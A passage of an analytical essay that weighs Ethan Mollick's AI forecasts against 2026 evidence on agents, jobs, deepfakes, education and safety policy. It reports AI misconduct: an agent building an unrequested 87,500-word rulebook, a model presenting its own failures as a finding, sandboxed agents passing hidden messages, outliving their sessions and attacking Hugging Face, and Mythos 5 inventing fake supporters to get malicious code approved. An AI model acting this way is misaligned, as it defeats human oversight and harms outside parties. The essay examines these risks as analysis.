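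He also repeated January's business test, this time asking for $20,000 a year in return for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan. Fable put the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped before the launch because he feared customers would get poor value for their money, so this business, like the prompt shop, was never tested on customers.

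The gaps appeared in longer projects. Mollick asked Fable to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. He found no major errors in the result, which covers 35 works. But the first version was dull, though accurate, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable's readings of the poems' rhythm and word choice were confident but didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after someone pointed it out.

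Fable showed a similar lack of judgement with a research paper, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on Mollick's trials. On first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But Fable had answered every criticism with another round of analysis and cut nothing, so the paper ran to 182 pages.

The oddest result came from a project to build 3D worlds. Teams of agents made 328 worlds in the first two days, but the quality varied and the teams kept repeating ideas. Three teams separately built a cyclone of animals, one of reindeer, one of manta rays and one of storks. Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. The agents decided that a new version had to beat the old one in 12 screenshots, which AI judges compared blind. Teams then improved only what the screenshots showed. The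 lead agent banned this, tightened the rules and kept adding one for each new problem without removing any. After 12 days the rulebook, which Mollick had never asked for, had reached 87,500 words. A world took about a day to get through all the checks, and output had fallen from hundreds a day to around a dozen.

Mollick had Fable bring in a second team of agents as consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output recovered to more than 30 a day. He admits that his vague instruction started the trouble, and he has seen good human organisations do the same. He is more concerned that Fable's many critics and judges only found faults and patched them. None checked whether the work as a whole had become too long, too repetitive or no fun.

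All this is Mollick's own account of trials he designed. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, could not afford to repeat them, but in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) he finds them convincing, assuming Mollick is honest. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI, which gave models its staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

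Fable 5.2 did not change the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, though the standard is strict and the tasks come from a single research organisation. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points to a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, but he expects little improvement on everyday tasks.

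The insiders' forecast has partly held under Mollick's computer-only definition, but it is on course to fail under the 2025 definition, since a model that does not quite equal experts at computer-based work is very unlikely to beat them across intellectual work in general. Mollick's own forecast that the jagged frontier would not be easy to smooth away has held, although the weak spots have moved from simple errors to taste and judgement.

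His term "Jagged AGI" doesn't help much in dating these developments. He first used it in April 2025 for o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which he called superhuman in some areas but unreliable enough to need human experts (Willison, 2025). The same term now covers a model that can direct dozens of teams of agents for days.

### AI that helps to build AI

How long this phase lasts depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. In March 2026 Mollick said this was an explicit goal of every major lab. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in January that his engineers barely wrote code any more, and that models good at coding and AI research could help build their successors. In February OpenAI called its latest Codex model the first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed that all the major labs were working on this kind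 of self-improvement, but warned that some abilities were still missing and that the risks were real. Mollick thought a shortage of computing power or data, or the difficulty of the research, might still hinder the labs. If they succeeded, he expected progress to become even faster.

These were again mostly insiders' claims, but this time an outside organisation was able to check one company's. METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers can't fully check the estimate. Five days later, Anthropic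 said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks. In Mollick's trials, Fable went wrong mostly where he had specified little, such as how much polish was enough or what would make a poetry course enjoyable. We can't infer from a doubled pace on tasks with clear goals how quickly models will improve at judgments like these.

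## Were the forecasts about work, false media, learning and readiness borne out?

### Freelance work

Mollick based his January 2024 forecast about work on a study of a large freelancing platform, and he expected similar effects to spread through the economy. The published version, *Who Is AI Replacing?*, shows that in the eight months after ChatGPT came out, postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell 21% relative to postings for more manual work. The absolute change depends on what happened to manual postings. If they had grown by 10%, for example, automatable postings would have fallen by about 13% (1.10 × 0.79 ≈ 0.87). The automatable jobs that remained were more complex and better paid.

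Newer figures from another study suggest that writing's share of freelance work kept shrinking while design's stayed roughly the same. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that content writing postings on the freelancing site Upwork fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Graphic design still made up 10.5% of postings in the first half of 2026, down only 0.14 percentage points in a year, while the share for video and animation grew.

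Chin and colleagues also looked for signs that people were using ChatGPT instead of hiring freelancers. For each of 63 kinds of work, they divided its share of ChatGPT conversations by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023. If ChatGPT is replacing freelancers, the kinds of work with high ratios should have lost ground on Upwork and those with low ratios should have gained. That was true of 43 of the 63. The other 20 moved in the opposite direction, so replacement explains at most part of the change. The test also misses anyone who replaced an illustrator with a different AI program. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the finding that clients still need freelancers who can use AI.

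### Jobs in the wider economy

The most detailed evidence on employees comes from the US payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left employment in the exposed group 19% below the level it would have reached by keeping pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

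Whether AI caused this is disputed, and one rival explanation is interest rates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet showing that jobs exposed to AI are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as finance, and that postings for these jobs began falling before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains when they control for exposure to rate rises, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data.

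A better test is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, but the results conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a Danish study that found the same pattern by age, but no link between a firm's hiring and whether it encouraged staff to use AI. This counts against the AI explanation but doesn't rule it out, since staff may use AI without encouragement. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, did find a link. They compared foreign affiliates of companies that had adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies across 41 countries. A parent company is unlikely to adopt AI because of hiring conditions at one branch abroad, so this comparison comes closer to isolating AI's effect. Juniors' share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, but mainly because senior employment grew.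 If a branch has 20 juniors and 80 seniors and hires 20 more seniors, juniors drop from 20% of staff to 17% without anyone losing a job.

The evidence on new graduates also seems to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had employment 5 percentage points lower at first and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both findings can be right, because a graduate who settles for a worse job is not unemployed, and losses in a few subjects may not show up in an average across all subjects.

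Mollick's forecast partly held. Effects like those on freelancers have reached one group of employees, young people in exposed jobs, but have not spread through the whole economy. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap. At the end of 2025, Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that AI was "probably not responsible for large-scale labor market changes yet". A year later, that is still a fair description of the workforce as a whole.

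### Does AI still help weaker performers most?

In 2024 Mollick thought AI helped weak performers most, but he added that this might be temporary. Weak performers would gain most if people mostly hand in what the AI produces. If someone's own work has quality *q* and the AI's has quality *A*, handing in the AI's work raises the quality by *A* − *q*, which is largest for the weakest worker and zero for anyone already as good as the AI. But if the benefit depends on knowing what to ask and which answers to trust, strong performers may gain more.

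Recent research mostly measures who gets hired, which is a different question, and even in hiring, experience does not reliably protect people. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) found that top-rated freelancers in work exposed to AI lost as much as everyone else and may have lost more. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study which found that demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices in work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that experienced employees gained in occupations that depend on know-how learned through practice, while young employees lost out in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge.

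These results are compatible with AI still helping beginners most, and might partly result from it. If an AI working alone produces the same work as a beginner using AI, a firm has little reason to hire the beginner, however much the tool would have improved their work. So Mollick's suggestion that the levelling might be temporary is *not checkable* from hiring data. Checking it would take new trials like the one at Boston Consulting Group, run with current models.

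### Fakes and cyberattacks

Mollick made a fake video of himself for *Signs and Portents* to show how easy it had become. He gave the company HeyGen 30 seconds of video and 30 seconds of his voice, and a few minutes later he had an avatar that would say anything in any language. He expected such fakes to multiply, especially around elections.

In US political advertising, heavy use of AI-generated media came in 2026 rather than 2024. Campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to one count reported by Nieman Lab in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026). That implies at most about $62,000 in 2024, a presidential election year. Republican-affiliated groups ran about 90% of the ads.

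Only some AI-generated ads were fakes in Mollick's sense. Some campaigns just used AI in place of stock footage, while others made deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Mollick's forecast *partly held*, because the surge he expected came late. Ad spending may be a little unfair to him as a measure, since it covers only paid promotion in one country and a fake can spread without anyone paying for it. It also doesn't show whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

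Mollick expected almost every area of information security to change during 2024. AI could already, for example, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots and write convincing emails that get people to click on malicious links. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents, but only since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones.

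The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not consider them novel. It said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. This forecast also *partly held*. AI has made attacks faster and cheaper, but about two years later than forecast, and the centre still recommends much the same defences. Mollick's argument that nobody could reverse the change, because anyone could already run open models on a home computer, has held up better. The centre now sees attackers using cheap open models, among other tools.

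### Learning

Mollick expected "a lot of progress" in AI for education in 2024, and based this forecast mainly on two experiments. In the first, people practised maths problems from the SAT, a US college admissions test, with help from GPT-4. They improved significantly, especially when GPT-4 had a simple prompt to explain well. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterward. Mollick does not give the size of the gain, and he cautions that the experiment tested guided practice, not a full tutor.

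The second was the Kenyan experiment, in which GPT-4's advice helped the best business owners and hurt the weakest. Some of the weaker owners got advice they couldn't follow, and many of their businesses were already in trouble. Mollick does not report the average effect across all owners, which anyone deciding whether to offer such a service would need to know. It could be close to zero if the losses offset the gains. The experiment is also weak evidence about education, because it measured business performance, and an owner can profit from good advice without learning anything.

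Most research since then can't settle the matter. A Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 (3%) could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, which fits the SAT result, but neither use helped consistently.

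In September 2026, without waiting for better evidence, the two largest US school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students. The bans show that the districts were not persuaded by AI's benefits nearly three years after Mollick urged teachers to experiment, but they don't show that AI harms learning.

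The forecast is *not checkable* because "progress" could mean different things. There has been plenty of progress in tools and in the number of students using them, but the review suggests there has been much less in reliably improving learning. In an interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mollick now describes AI as both "damaging schools" and a potential universal tutor.

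### Are people preparing?

In January 2025 Mollick complained that people were not preparing even for the AI they already had. Individuals were quick to use it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of US adults used language models at work by mid-2025. But this is little evidence that employers were prepared. In *Signs and Portents*, Mollick had described companies that ignored AI while their employees used it all the time.

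Mollick's forecast that in 2024 more executives would come to see AI as transformational very probably held, since any increase would have confirmed it. Companies have been slower to change. At the end of 2025 he cited surveys in which a very high percentage of senior executives reported returns from AI, a big change from earlier that year, but in March 2026 he wrote that "remarkably little has changed in most organizations".

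He also described an exception at StrongDM, a security software company, where a three-person team had set up what it called a Software Factory, in which people must not write or review the code. Coding agents work from human-written plans, and testing agents test the results in a simulated customer environment. The two groups pass the work back and forth until the software passes the agents' tests, and people then check the finished product. Each engineer is expected to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI.

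This is one small team at a software company, and software is where AI has changed work most. In *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence* (One Useful Thing, June 2026), Mollick reports Anthropic's statement that AI wrote 80% of its code and that each developer was shipping eight times as much. A reader objected that the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity, because much of it may be bloat. Mollick expects other fields to follow. But when the financial company Block cut 40% of its staff in February and implied that AI was the reason, he thought the company was probably using AI as an excuse.

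Governments have done more about the safety of AI models than about the changes in work and education that worry Mollick. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and neither includes guidance for employers on junior staff or for schools on what to teach.

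Mollick's complaint has held up for work and education, but it is less fair to governments' efforts on safety. He told Mills that chief executives "don't know what to do with this technology", and he wants policies that encourage firms to use AI to support workers instead of replacing them. The ADP data partly supports him, because the losses among young workers are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. But a policy would have to change how firms use AI, and firms may not want to change. Mollick says most chief executives he talks to don't want pure automation, because a company gains no advantage over its rivals by firing everyone. A reader of *Agency and Agents*, his August 2026 post on One Useful Thing, thinks he expects too much benevolence from managers, because they have no reason to protect the enjoyable parts of a job if doing so makes automation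 less efficient.

### Existential risk and the Hugging Face break-in

Mollick thinks people are unprepared partly because they talk too much about whether AI will kill everyone. He told Mills that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from harms already on their way, such as the effect on jobs. He had argued in TIME in 2024 that a focus on apocalyptic events "robs most of us of our agency", because it reduces AI to something that a few people either build or don't.

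The obvious objection is that Mollick gives existential risk too little weight. A danger is no less likely because it makes people feel powerless, and fear can also move people to act, as Mollick himself assumes when he urges readers to shape AI before others do it for them. Attention to one risk doesn't always come at the expense of another, since an outside auditor who can inspect a lab's models could look for both kinds of harm. Mollick is right that governments' time is limited, and the agreements of late 2026 do lean toward safety. But "all the attention" is an exaggeration, since the school bans, for instance, had nothing to do with extinction.

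An incident in July 2026 made the disagreement more concrete. According to One Useful Thing, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents without the usual safeguards. It kept each agent in a sandbox, a closed space with no access to the internet or to other agents. But the agents shared a service for downloading software, and in May some of them discovered that they could leave files there for others to read. OpenAI erased these messages when it rebuilt the service after a separate security problem, but the staff responsible had not understood what the agents were using it for. When tests resumed in July, the agents rediscovered the trick.

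Some of the July tasks were impossible. The agents had found a way to cheat and produce correct answers, but they believed that a system they called the Grader would inspect their methods. No such system existed, and the real scoring checked only whether an answer was right. Each agent shut down when it used up its computing allowance, so some left programs running that would report on the grading to agents still at work. Others urged reluctant agents to sacrifice their own results for the group. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, to find out more about the grading, and ran code on its servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) also concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

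The break-in supports the worry that people could lose control of AI. Hundreds of agents escaped their confinement, worked together for a purpose nobody had given them, and attacked an outside company before OpenAI understood what was happening. Much more capable agents doing the same thing could be far harder to stop. Mollick accepts that these risks are "not hypothetical" but sets them aside to discuss how offices should organise work with agents, which is what his critics complain about.

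It also supports Mollick in one respect. The agents caused trouble while working on impossible tasks, with a shared service that nobody was watching closely and no instruction to ask a person for help, and they did not need superhuman intelligence or a wish to harm anyone to do so. Companies can fix these conditions now, without agreeing on the odds of extinction. Mollick proposes a "Twilight Factory", in which agents do most of the work but turn to people for approval, expertise, fresh ideas and decisions that people would find interesting. The agents would need permission to spend money, contact outsiders or open sensitive material.

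Another case in the same post shows how approval could fail. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge and deliberately let it use the internet. The agent submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, disguised as part of a bug fix. When it found that a person had to approve the change, it invented other people to argue in its favour. When someone noticed, it tried to make its earlier activity look innocent. No harm resulted, and the institute doesn't know whether the agent understood that the people it was contacting were real. But the project already had the safeguard Mollick recommends, human approval, and the agent tried to deceive the person who had to give it. Mollick jokes that fake coworkers don't count as approval, but he doesn't explain how a manager would spot them.
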